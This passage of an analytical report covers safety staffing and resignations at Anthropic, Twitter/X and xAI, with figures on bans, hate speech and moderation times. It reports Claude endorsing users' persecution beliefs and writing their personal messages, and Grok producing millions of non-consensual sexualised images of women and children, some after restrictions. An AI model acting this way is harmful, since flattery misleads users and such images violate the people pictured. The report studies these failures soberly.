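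A lack of expertise is a more plausible weakness than a lack of staff. O'Leary said that behavioural experts "now help us assess difficult cases", which suggests that they did not do so routinely before, and judging whether a violent fantasy is turning into a plan is a specialised skill. The plaintiffs, however, say that the investigators were trained threat-assessment professionals and judged the case correctly. If so, OpenAI had the expertise but did not follow the investigators' advice.

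Staffing could have mattered more after the ban, when the second account went unnoticed for months. More engineers working on detecting returning users might have found it. Vallone and Beiermeister left during those months, but their teams wrote rules and did not search for banned users. No published account gives the size, caseloads or vacancies of the detection and investigation teams, and those figures would be needed to show that understaffing played any part.

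## Anthropic's safeguards team and a resignation in 2026

Anthropic doesn't publish staff numbers for its trust and safety work either, but it does publish how many accounts it bans. It banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Its Safeguards organisation is responsible for this work. On February 9, the head of the Safeguards research team resigned, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril", and some journalists wrote as if Anthropic had lost its head of safety.

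### Who runs Safeguards

Anthropic's Safeguards team writes the usage policy, advises on Claude's training, builds classifiers and closes accounts. When staff write rules, they consider five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to a person's autonomy. Anthropic describes this as a way of thinking rather than a formal grading system. It helps staff assess uses whose harm isn't obvious. For example, a lonely user who lets Claude make every decision may lose some autonomy.

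Dave Orr, who came from Google DeepMind in 2025, leads the whole safeguards organisation. In a comment on a hiring post that year, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, he wrote that he had joined a few weeks earlier and that everything except his commute was amazing, though he allowed for "some honeymoon effect". His profile still listed him as Safeguards lead in April 2026.

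Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, previously built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. Ryn Linthicum led mental health policy at TikTok and now heads the Anthropic team that covers child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*.

Mrinank Sharma led the Safeguards Research Team, one part of Anthropic's safeguards function, from the team's launch in 2025 until he resigned. The team looked for weaknesses in the safeguards and built monitoring tools for the rest of the organisation. An unofficial summary of the launch announcement, *Introducing Safeguards Research Team*, lists nine other members.

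Safeguards has to compete with alignment teams for researchers, including Anthropic's own. One reader of the hiring post replied that most people who could do the job "could do something even better", such as preventing misalignment. The reader argued that Anthropic can stop misuse only of its own models, while most of the danger comes from other companies' models and from stolen or downloadable ones. Orr agreed that alignment was very important, but said that companies copy each other's precautions, and that Anthropic's had influenced him when he was at DeepMind. The reader was judging jobs by how much they reduce the risk of catastrophe. Some of the people Safeguards wants to hire will do the same, and will see a team that also handles scams and child abuse as their second choice.

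### Bans and appeals

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024. Its later updates reported 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (August 2025 update) and 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 update).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
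| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In its two 2026 updates, Anthropic mentions bans for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country, while in earlier updates it mentions only the usage policy. This makes comparisons with the earlier periods unreliable, but it doesn't explain the eightfold jump, because the wording was the same before and after the jump. More users, fake accounts created in bulk, or stricter detection could each explain part of the rise, but Anthropic doesn't break down the bans by reason.

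The total works out to about 63,000 bans a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, Anthropic would need roughly 650 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Software almost certainly makes most of these decisions, leaving the disputed ones to human reviewers. Appeals came to about 2,200 a day.

Reversals rose about 25-fold, much faster than bans. Either the system banned more innocent people or appeal reviewers became more willing to believe users. The figures can't show how many bans were wrong, because only 3 or 4 per cent of banned users appealed. Someone running 500 fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but an innocent user may also switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

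Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Hash matching against known abuse images produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for uncatalogued abuse images produced another 2,018.

### What Sharma wrote

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to The American Bazaar, which cites his LinkedIn profile. He studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, and developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. His last project there was about how AI assistants might "distort our humanity". The week before he left, he and his co-authors published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They found that Claude sometimes endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send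 unchanged.

*A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints the resignation letter in full. Sharma wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at the company and that he was worried about a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in the organisation and in society. He planned to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry, and ended the letter with a poem by William Stafford.

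Sharma did not name a decision, product or executive he objected to, or accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule or releasing an unsafe model. He praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions. His most specific remark about the company was that he was especially proud of "internal transparency mechanisms" that helped staff live up to their values. He didn't explain what these were, but he presumably thought the company needed them.

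The letter was open to interpretation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure* took it to mean that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and compared his departure with those from OpenAI. NDTV reported that commentators suspected a compromise on safety. Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026) overstated his role in its headline and set the resignation against the company's reported pursuit of a $350 billion valuation. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) was closer to the text, describing a moral resignation that expressed sorrow without accusing anyone. Still, Sharma did complain about the company when he wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", even if he made the same complaint about himself and everyone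 else.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that both companies were focused on beating each other and were not acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

### The work before and after February

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The next full report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September 2026, so the longest gap between reports grew from five months to ten. The work continued in the meantime, and the report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. One Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations. In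 another case, criminals ran attacks for about three weeks with a stolen key to an AI service account that belonged to one of their victims.

These reports are weak evidence about Sharma's departure because, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they come from a different team, the threat intelligence team. Anthropic also chooses its most notable cases to publish, so readers can't tell what share of misuse it catches.

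A test of the classifiers is closer to what Sharma's team did. On February 19, ten days after he left, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal system that could find flaws in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic set the target and judged the result itself, but it had described the task as a research problem with unpredictable progress, and a research team in serious trouble would probably have finished late.

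Anthropic also continued hiring. In mid-2025 it advertised for an analyst to expand its enforcement against child abuse (Anthropic, *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being*). *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company wanted specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological harm. It was also still advertising for child-safety and fraud analysts. Job advertisements can't show whether a team is growing or replacing people who left.

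In September the company introduced a monitoring system for businesses that don't let it keep their data, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). Analysts normally can't review a conversation that the company hasn't stored, so it has to rely more on automated checks for these customers.

The biggest change was to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules on catastrophic risk. Early in 2026 the company replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0, and Anthropic (2026) lists four more versions by July. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argued that the rewrite broke earlier promises. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said Anthropic was dropping its "veneer of safety". She also thought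 the company had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm chatbots already do. Sharma's letter does not mention the rewrite, but someone in his job may well have known about it, which makes The Decoder's interpretation more plausible than the letter alone does.

But Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk in late February, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Only senior executives could have refused a customer of that size, so the episode is little evidence of how much influence Safeguards has. It is some evidence against the idea that the company had stopped making sacrifices for its principles.

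### The release pause

On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (its most capable ones) because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage but conflates the pause with a separate decision to delay pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The pause pushed back launches already planned, while the pretraining delay affects a model that does not exist yet. Neither decision withdraws models already on sale.

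The need for a better filter can delay a launch. Suppose users make 1,000 seriously dangerous requests a month and the filter stops 980. If a new model is ten times as useful to the people making those requests, the filter can miss only two, rather than 20, without increasing the expected harm, so it has to catch 99.8 per cent instead of 98. The company could get there immediately by flagging anything remotely suspicious, but it would then turn away many more innocent customers, like the Fable 5 user who asked about mitochondria. Waiting gives engineers time to build a filter that is better at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones.

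Trust and safety staff often complain that they can't delay a product, but in this case the state of the Safeguards team's filters delayed one. Anthropic's written scaling policy may have helped. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy requires stronger protections for more capable models, so staff who want to delay a release don't have to rely on persuasion alone. But Amodei did not disclose who asked for the pause, or whether Safeguards could have insisted on it if he had disagreed.

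Amodei called such delays "costly", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue many times for its mission. Investors seemed unworried this time. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. She also describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, so the announcement had some public relations value. Outsiders can't see the standard that the classifiers failed to meet, but evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture are better placed to check because they now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models.

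The pause could also be a sign of weakness in Safeguards. Sharma had developed and deployed defences against biological misuse, and nine months after he left, the company's filters were below standard. His departure may have weakened the team, or the models may have improved too fast for any team to keep up. The early finish on the classifier test slightly favours the second explanation.

### Why the work carried on

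The organisation's structure probably explains most of the continuity. Sharma's resignation left Orr in charge and the teams that write policy and investigate accounts intact. When Dave Willner left OpenAI, by contrast, the chief technology officer had to run trust and safety herself. The coverage of Sharma's exit names no successor, so any damage would have been greatest in the research team, and outsiders can see little of its daily work.

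Anthropic's commercial success made the loss easier to absorb. In November the company announced that it was moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Few trust and safety teams have an employer that can do this. The same success may also have created some of the pressures that Sharma described.

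Anthropic has also recruited experienced people from other companies, including Orr, Klein and Linthicum. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Such hiring helps Anthropic but doesn't make the field more stable, since DeepMind had to replace Orr. Anthropic also loses people to other companies. Dylan Scandinaro, one of its safety researchers, left in early February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness.

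Anthropic's record is too short to show that it is better than OpenAI at keeping its safety leaders. Sharma ran his team for about a year. Orr arrived in 2025, so even if he still holds the job in December 2026, he has held it only about as long as Willner held his.

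## Twitter after the cuts of 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their trust and safety teams, so outsiders can't tell how much a departure weakened them. But in June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required Twitter to report how many safety staff it had before and after Elon Musk bought it. Academics have also measured hate speech on the platform over much the same months. Twitter, which Musk renamed X, is therefore a good case for testing the common belief that cutting safety staff makes a platform more harmful.

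### Three heads of safety

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022, and fired many of its top executives. Layoffs and resignations then cut the workforce by about 80 per cent, according to Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*. In December the company disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers.

Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, stayed for a few weeks. He resigned shortly after the botched launch of Twitter Blue, according to Gadgetblog's *X names its third head of safety in less than two years*. The subscription let anyone buy the check mark, which had previously meant that Twitter had confirmed who owned an account, and impersonators soon bought it.

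Ella Irwin replaced him and held the job for seven months, according to CNN's *Elon Musk’s X names new head of safety*. She gave no specific reason for resigning in June 2023, but The Business Journal (2024) notes that Musk had complained publicly a few days earlier about how the platform handled posts on transgender topics.

The post then stayed empty for nine months, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk's X names new head of safety after position was open* (2024). X filled it in April 2024 by promoting Kylie McRoberts, who had worked there for nearly four years, CNN reported. She had worked on labels that make moderation decisions more transparent and on a new safety centre in Austin, Texas, according to a company statement in Ripples Nigeria's *X appoints third head of safety in less than two years*. X also hired Yale Cohen to run brand safety, the separate job of reassuring advertisers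 about what appears next to their ads.

Dave Willner's seventeen months at OpenAI were more than twice Irwin's seven. Roth and Irwin had an unusual boss. Musk owned the company and criticised its moderation in public, so a head of safety could lose an argument with him in front of millions of people.

X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024), which European law requires, covers October 21, 2023 to March 31, 2024. The head of safety post was vacant throughout that period. X received 238,108 reports of illegal content from the EU and took a median of 2.7 hours to resolve one. It continued to process reports during the vacancy, much as OpenAI's enforcement work continued after Willner left. But handling times don't indicate whether anyone was arguing with Musk about the rules, which is the part of the job most likely to go undone when the post is empty.

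### Who lost their jobs

eSafety's *Key Findings Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) compares the company's staff on the day before the purchase with its staff seven months later.

| Staff | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Reviewers employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
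| Reviewers on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Trust and safety staff in Asia-Pacific | 111 | 61 | −45% |
| Trust and safety staff in Australia | 1 | 0 | −100% |
| Staff dedicated to hateful conduct | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The well-known figure of an 80 per cent cut is about right for the company as a whole and for its safety engineers, but not for its reviewers. Counting employees and contractors together, Twitter had 2,720 reviewers before the purchase and 2,356 in May 2023, a fall of 13 per cent. Most were contractors in the Asia-Pacific region, where the number fell by only 7 per cent. Even before the purchase, Twitter had nobody who worked only on hateful conduct, so Musk can't have disbanded a hate speech team.

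The rows overlap. Asia-Pacific had 111 trust and safety staff but more than 2,000 reviewers, so the regional staff count must exclude most reviewers. Subtracting one row from another would therefore not show how many policy writers or investigators left.

Losing 224 of 279 engineers probably mattered more than losing one reviewer in eight. A classifier keeps running after its engineers leave, but someone has to retrain it as people find new spellings and other tricks to evade it.

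The number of reviewers kept falling after the widely reported layoffs. X's EU report for the period to March 2024 lists 1,726 people working in content moderation worldwide, and its later *DSA Transparency Report*, for an April-to-September period, lists 1,275. If X counted the same kinds of worker as it did for eSafety, it lost 364 reviewers in the seven months after the purchase and another 1,081 afterwards, more than half of those it had at the time of the purchase. The total fell even though X had said in early 2024 that it would hire 100 new safety employees.

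In the later EU report, 422 of the remaining reviewers, about a third, had spent less than a year in their current role. (The breakdown by experience adds up to 1,329 people, slightly more than X's stated total.) Some of the 422 may have moved from another queue, but a shrinking workforce with that many newcomers must also be losing many experienced people.

### Hate speech before and after the purchase

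*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) covers the platform from January 2022 to June 9, 2023, a few days after Irwin's departure. The study therefore covers the same period as the eSafety figures but does not address the vacancy that followed.

The researchers sampled posts at random five-minute intervals and kept those that contained a term from a list of slurs. They then used Perspective, a Google tool that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion, to remove the less toxic posts and the sexually explicit ones. They read 100 of the remaining posts and judged 91 to be hateful. The others included posts by people reclaiming a slur or objecting to it. To check whether people were simply posting more, the researchers also collected ordinary posts containing the words "thing", "any" or "tell".

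| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Homophobic posts | 1,310 | 1,737 | about +33% |
| Racist posts | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Transphobic posts | 115 | 418 | +260% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hate posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |

The hate sample contains only about 3,000 posts, which the researchers scaled up to weekly estimates, so the percentages are more useful than the totals. The rise looks solid, since it holds when reposts are excluded and when a different Perspective filter is used. The worst week came in April 2023, when the beer brand Bud Light featured a transgender influencer in an advertisement, but leaving that week out only reduces the rise to 44 per cent.

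The paper's figures for likes are inconsistent. Its abstract says that likes on hate posts doubled, but the results give a rise of 70 per cent. For ordinary posts, the text gives a rise of 4 per cent in one place and 24 per cent in another, while the weekly averages imply 32 per cent. On any of these figures, likes rose much more on hate posts than on ordinary posts, but most of the extra likes came from an increase in the number of posts. The average hate post received 2.4 likes before the purchase and 2.7 after it, a rise of 13 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for ordinary posts.

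Shorter studies looked at the weeks around the purchase. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), by Hickey, Schmitz and others, followed people who had posted hateful tweets and measured how often they did so in the month before and the month after. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024) tracked 32 ethnic slurs and the networks of users around them over a similar window. These periods are too short to distinguish a burst of provocation from a lasting change. The 2025 study covered a longer period and found that the higher level persisted until at least May 2023.

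### X's own figures

Musk has always disputed this. On November 23, 2022, he said that views of hate speech had spiked after the purchase and then dropped below their earlier level, and in December he said they were still declining. Hickey and colleagues had no data on views from before the purchase, so they used likes as a stand-in. Posts with more likes tended to have more views in the 2023 data (a correlation of 0.61), but likes can't directly refute a claim about views. X did not publish enough detail for anyone to repeat its calculation, and it may define hate speech differently from the researchers, since it treats "cisgender" as a slur.

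X also said that 0.0123 per cent of posts broke its rules in the first half of 2024, as Digiday reported, and that it had suspended about 5.3 million accounts. It calculated the share by dividing the 10.7 million posts it had removed or labelled by all the posts on the platform. The figure therefore measures how much X enforced its rules, and it would have fallen to zero if X had stopped enforcing them, however many posts broke them.

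The EU report for the winter of 2023–24 is more informative because it shows what X did with the hateful posts it found. X removed 3,598 posts for hateful conduct and suspended 714 accounts. It labelled another 475,708 posts to limit their reach, an approach it calls "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach". Software applied 92 per cent of those labels automatically. When users complained about reach labels of any kind, X reversed its decision 55 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for account suspensions, so the software made many mistakes.

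Academic studies that count slurs on X will include those in labeled posts, because most of the posts that X labels stay on the platform. A team of any size that applied this rule correctly would leave them up, so their presence doesn't show that the team is too small.

### How much could the staff cuts explain?

The two tables show a 30 per cent cut in staff and a 50 per cent rise in hate speech, but the layoffs can't have started the rise. The weekly figures began to increase just before Musk took over, when Twitter still had all 4,062 of its safety staff. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected him to allow more, since he had promised to loosen moderation. The layoffs might still have sustained the rise.

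The size of the rise is also hard to explain by the cut in reviewers. If the same number of people kept trying to post hateful content, and a 13 per cent cut in reviewers led to a 13 per cent cut in removals, reviewers would need to have been removing nearly 80 per cent of hateful posts before the purchase for the number left on the platform to increase by half. Out of every 100 such posts, 21 would have stayed up before the cuts and 31 after. Removing 80 per cent would be a very high success rate for any moderation team, especially with slurs, which people often use in replies that nobody reports.

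The loss of engineers is a more plausible cause of the jump in hate speech, but the jump had already happened by the time they left. If automated removals had fallen by 80 per cent, the classifiers would only need to have been catching about 40 per cent of hateful posts before to explain the size of the jump. But software doesn't stop working in proportion to the number of people who leave. It gets worse gradually, as abusers find ways around it and nobody fixes the holes, so one would expect hate speech to climb slowly over the winter.

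The three kinds of hate speech also rose by very different amounts. Transphobic posts more than tripled, while homophobic posts rose by a third. A general shortage of staff should have affected all three kinds in roughly the same way. These averages leave out each category's worst week, so the beer advertisement can't explain the whole difference. Transgender rights had become a prominent political issue in the United States, and in April 2023 Twitter removed protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. Both would produce an uneven rise.

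During those months, Twitter also reinstated influential accounts that it had suspended for promoting hate. Many users moved to Mastodon and other rivals, and environmental activists became less active, so the people posting in 2023 differed somewhat from those posting in 2022. The ranking system, which chooses what users see, may have shown hateful posts to people who had liked similar ones. The US also held midterm elections in November 2022.

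The 2023 study partly accounts for the change in users by measuring the same people before and after. If each of them posted more hate, new arrivals can't be the reason. But the study chose people because they had posted hate around that time, which can make the amount of hate in that period look unusually high even if nothing changed.

Together, the studies rule out the explanations that would have suited Musk best, which are that hate speech rose merely because people were posting more or that trolls celebrating the sale caused a brief surge. But the studies can't show how much of the rise came from the layoffs, the looser rules, the returning accounts or the politics of the time. Hickey and colleagues say they can't attribute the increase to any policy at X. They also had no comparison platform. If slurs had also risen by 30 per cent on Reddit over the same months, for example, much less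 of the rise would need an explanation specific to Twitter.

### Spam and slow replies

Spam is a better test of the cuts' effects than hate speech, because Musk loosened the rules on hate speech but wanted stricter action against spam. He had promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". If spam still got worse, looser rules could hardly be the reason, and the loss of engineers would be an obvious possible cause.

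Hickey and colleagues looked for coordinated accounts, meaning those that posted the same hashtags in the same order, shared the same reposts or were active at the same times. Each method found roughly 4,000 such accounts out of 3.1 million. The flagged accounts posted about as much after the purchase as before. The methods are designed to avoid false alarms but still make some mistakes, such as flagging the National Basketball Association.

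Other measures got worse. A random sample of 100 accounts from after the purchase scored higher on a test for automated behaviour than 100 from before, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave more weight to the busiest accounts. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies and shares had been declining but began to increase after the purchase. Many such posts are spam, but many ordinary users also write about Bitcoin.

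These results are embarrassing for Musk, who had promised a reduction that didn't happen. They also support his critics less than they seem to, because coordinated activity stayed about the same after Twitter lost four fifths of its safety engineers. The existing software may have been good enough to keep working for seven months. In X's EU figures for the winter of 2023–24, automated systems made more than 96 per cent of suspensions for spam and platform manipulation.

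Response times are a more direct measure of staffing, because reviewers can work only so fast. Suppose a team receives 900 reports a day and can handle 1,000. If it loses 13 per cent of its people, it can handle only 870, and the backlog grows by 30 a day. After a month, 900 reports are waiting and users wait about a day longer for a response, even though the rules haven't changed.

X told the Australian regulator that after the purchase its median time to respond to reports of hateful conduct rose by 20 per cent for public posts and by 75 per cent for direct messages. This is probably the best evidence that the cuts affected users. It isn't conclusive, because a rise in hateful posts would also bring more reports, which would slow responses even with a full team.

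The EU reports also contain weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the winter of 2023–24, X received 13 removal orders from national authorities and took a median of 4.1 hours to deal with them. In the later reporting period, when it had fewer reviewers, it took a median of 6.2 hours to deal with eight orders about unsafe products. The few other orders took between about 6 and 47 hours. There are too few orders to prove much, and lawyers may have handled some of them.

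How quickly X handles reports of illegal content is still in dispute. X reported a median of 2.7 hours in the EU, but in May 2026 it had to promise the British regulator much slower targets for hate and terrorist material (Ofcom, 2026). It will review these reports within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. Ofcom said the targets would give British users some of the strongest protections on X anywhere.

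The EU figure covers every kind of illegal content, from counterfeit goods to violence, which may explain part of the gap. A median also doesn't show how long the slowest reviews take. If X reviewed 60 out of 100 reports in two hours each and the other 40 in 60 hours each, the median would be two hours, but the average would be more than 25 hours and X would miss both of its British targets.

X passed an easier test in late 2025, when campaign groups and public bodies sent notices of alleged hate speech to five platforms over about six weeks. All five met their commitment to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). The Commission changed its method for this round, so the results aren't comparable with those from before the purchase.

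Ofcom received the first of X's quarterly reports in October (Ofcom, 2026). X was reviewing posts faster, but Ofcom was still worried about how effectively it took down illegal ones, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. (Ofcom is separately investigating X over its chatbot, Grok.) Hiring more reviewers can speed up review, but it does little to correct lenient decisions. Outsiders have trouble even measuring that leniency. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* criticizes X's EU report for not meaningfully connecting the number of hate speech reports X receives with the number of posts it removes.

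Comparing languages could isolate the effect of staffing better than anything published about X's English posts. X has the same owner, much the same rules and the same ranking system in Amsterdam and London, but very different numbers of reviewers for Dutch and English. In the 2024 report, 1,535 of X's 1,726 reviewers had English as their main working language. Two had Italian, one had Polish and none had Dutch, although users in the Netherlands sent 7,860 reports of illegal content in just over five months. Hickey and colleagues studied only English, which accounts for about 31 per cent of posts. If thin staffing harms users, the harm should appear first in languages like Dutch and Polish.

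Researchers would need data for that, and X cut off Hickey and colleagues' access while they were still collecting theirs. Researchers' access may improve. The European Commission ruled that X had broken the Digital Services Act, and in July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply, which covers access to data for researchers (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

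## xAI and the Grok image scandal of January 2026

In December 2025 X added an image editor that anyone with an account could use in public. The editor was part of Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which now owns X. Within two weeks Grok had generated millions of sexualised images at users' request, mostly of women and sometimes of children. xAI had only a few safety staff, and three senior ones had announced just before the surge that they were leaving. Former employees also say xAI had been loosening its limits on sexual material for months, so understaffing may not fully explain what happened.

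### How the images spread

Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to put the person in a bikini. Grok would then post the altered picture in the same thread, where anyone, including the person pictured, could see it.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) compares this with the older way of making such images. Someone previously had to find a "nudifier" app, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it elsewhere, whereas on X a single reply did all of this.

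The trend may have started harmlessly. *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, Gold's CNN report from early January, cites a finding by the detection firm Copyleaks that adult-content creators had asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves to use as marketing. Almost immediately, other users requested similar pictures of women who had not consented.

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of Grok's image editor rose sharply. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

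### How many images

Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the pictures from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual images. People then checked a selection by hand. At least 41 per cent of the pictures were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, produced a higher estimate of about three million sexualised images. It classified 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000, or 65 per cent, as sexualised and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made from December 29 to January 8, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which probably explains most of the gap. Musk sued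 the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech, so it is not a neutral party, but the newspaper's separate count supports the general scale.

The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, and staff checked all the images of children by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber. Because CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 such images depends on these 101 cases, chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This goes further than the sample allows, because an image CCDH classed as sexualised would not necessarily meet a legal definition of abuse material.

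None of these figures shows how many images were non-consensual. Newswav reports that CCDH could not tell whether the people pictured had agreed, or whether the original photographs were already sexualised. The total would therefore include a woman's edit of her own beach photograph. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined the requests in a much smaller sample of about 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, according to The Guardian.

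### The restrictions, in order

xAI's first answer to journalists was an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies". Many people took a contrite message on Grok's account for a company apology, but Grok had generated it at a user's request, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out. On January 1 an xAI employee replied to a complaint on X that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails. On January 3 Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X suspended some accounts and removed some images, but the editor stayed open to everyone.

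On January 8, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) explains that subscribers have a payment card on file, so the company could in theory identify abusers more easily. Critics said X was now charging for the abuse. The number of images fell sharply.

On January 14, two weeks after Musk's bikini post, X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers (Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Users could also still make sexual images privately on Grok's separate app and website. The company promised to block images of real people in revealing clothing there too, but only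 where they were illegal. The Washington Post found that American users of the app could still make them.

Fontana and colleagues studied the sexualised images Grok was still producing on X. They collected two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27 and examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing non-consensual sexualised images of real people. After human checks, the researchers put the number at about 1,500, or 3 per cent of the conversations examined. Most requests were for a small change, such as a more revealing outfit, a different pose or thinner fabric. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

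The 65 per cent and 3 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because CCDH counted every sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those that a user had explicitly requested of a real person without consent. But the latter result does show that the January block let some images through for months. In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

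### Who was working on safety

The best account of xAI's staffing is Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two people told the newspaper that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior leaders in product safety, AI safety and model behaviour was responsible for other widespread harms. Later articles often quote the team's size as if it included everyone who might have stopped the images.

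Three of those leaders announced their departures in early December. According to Gold, they were Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes a model's behaviour) and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led post-training for Grok's personality and behaviour. No successors appear in the coverage, so the posts were probably empty or filled by stand-ins when the surge began.

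It is less clear why they left. A former employee told The Verge (*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*) that the company had let the safety team go, and that this was partly why Grok had turned towards sexual content. That account comes from one anonymous person, and the three leaders had presented leaving as their own decision. Another former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder. Musk said that some of the winter's departures were part of a reorganisation to improve "speed of execution". None of the reorganised company's four main areas was for safety. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety efforts, left in February (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*).

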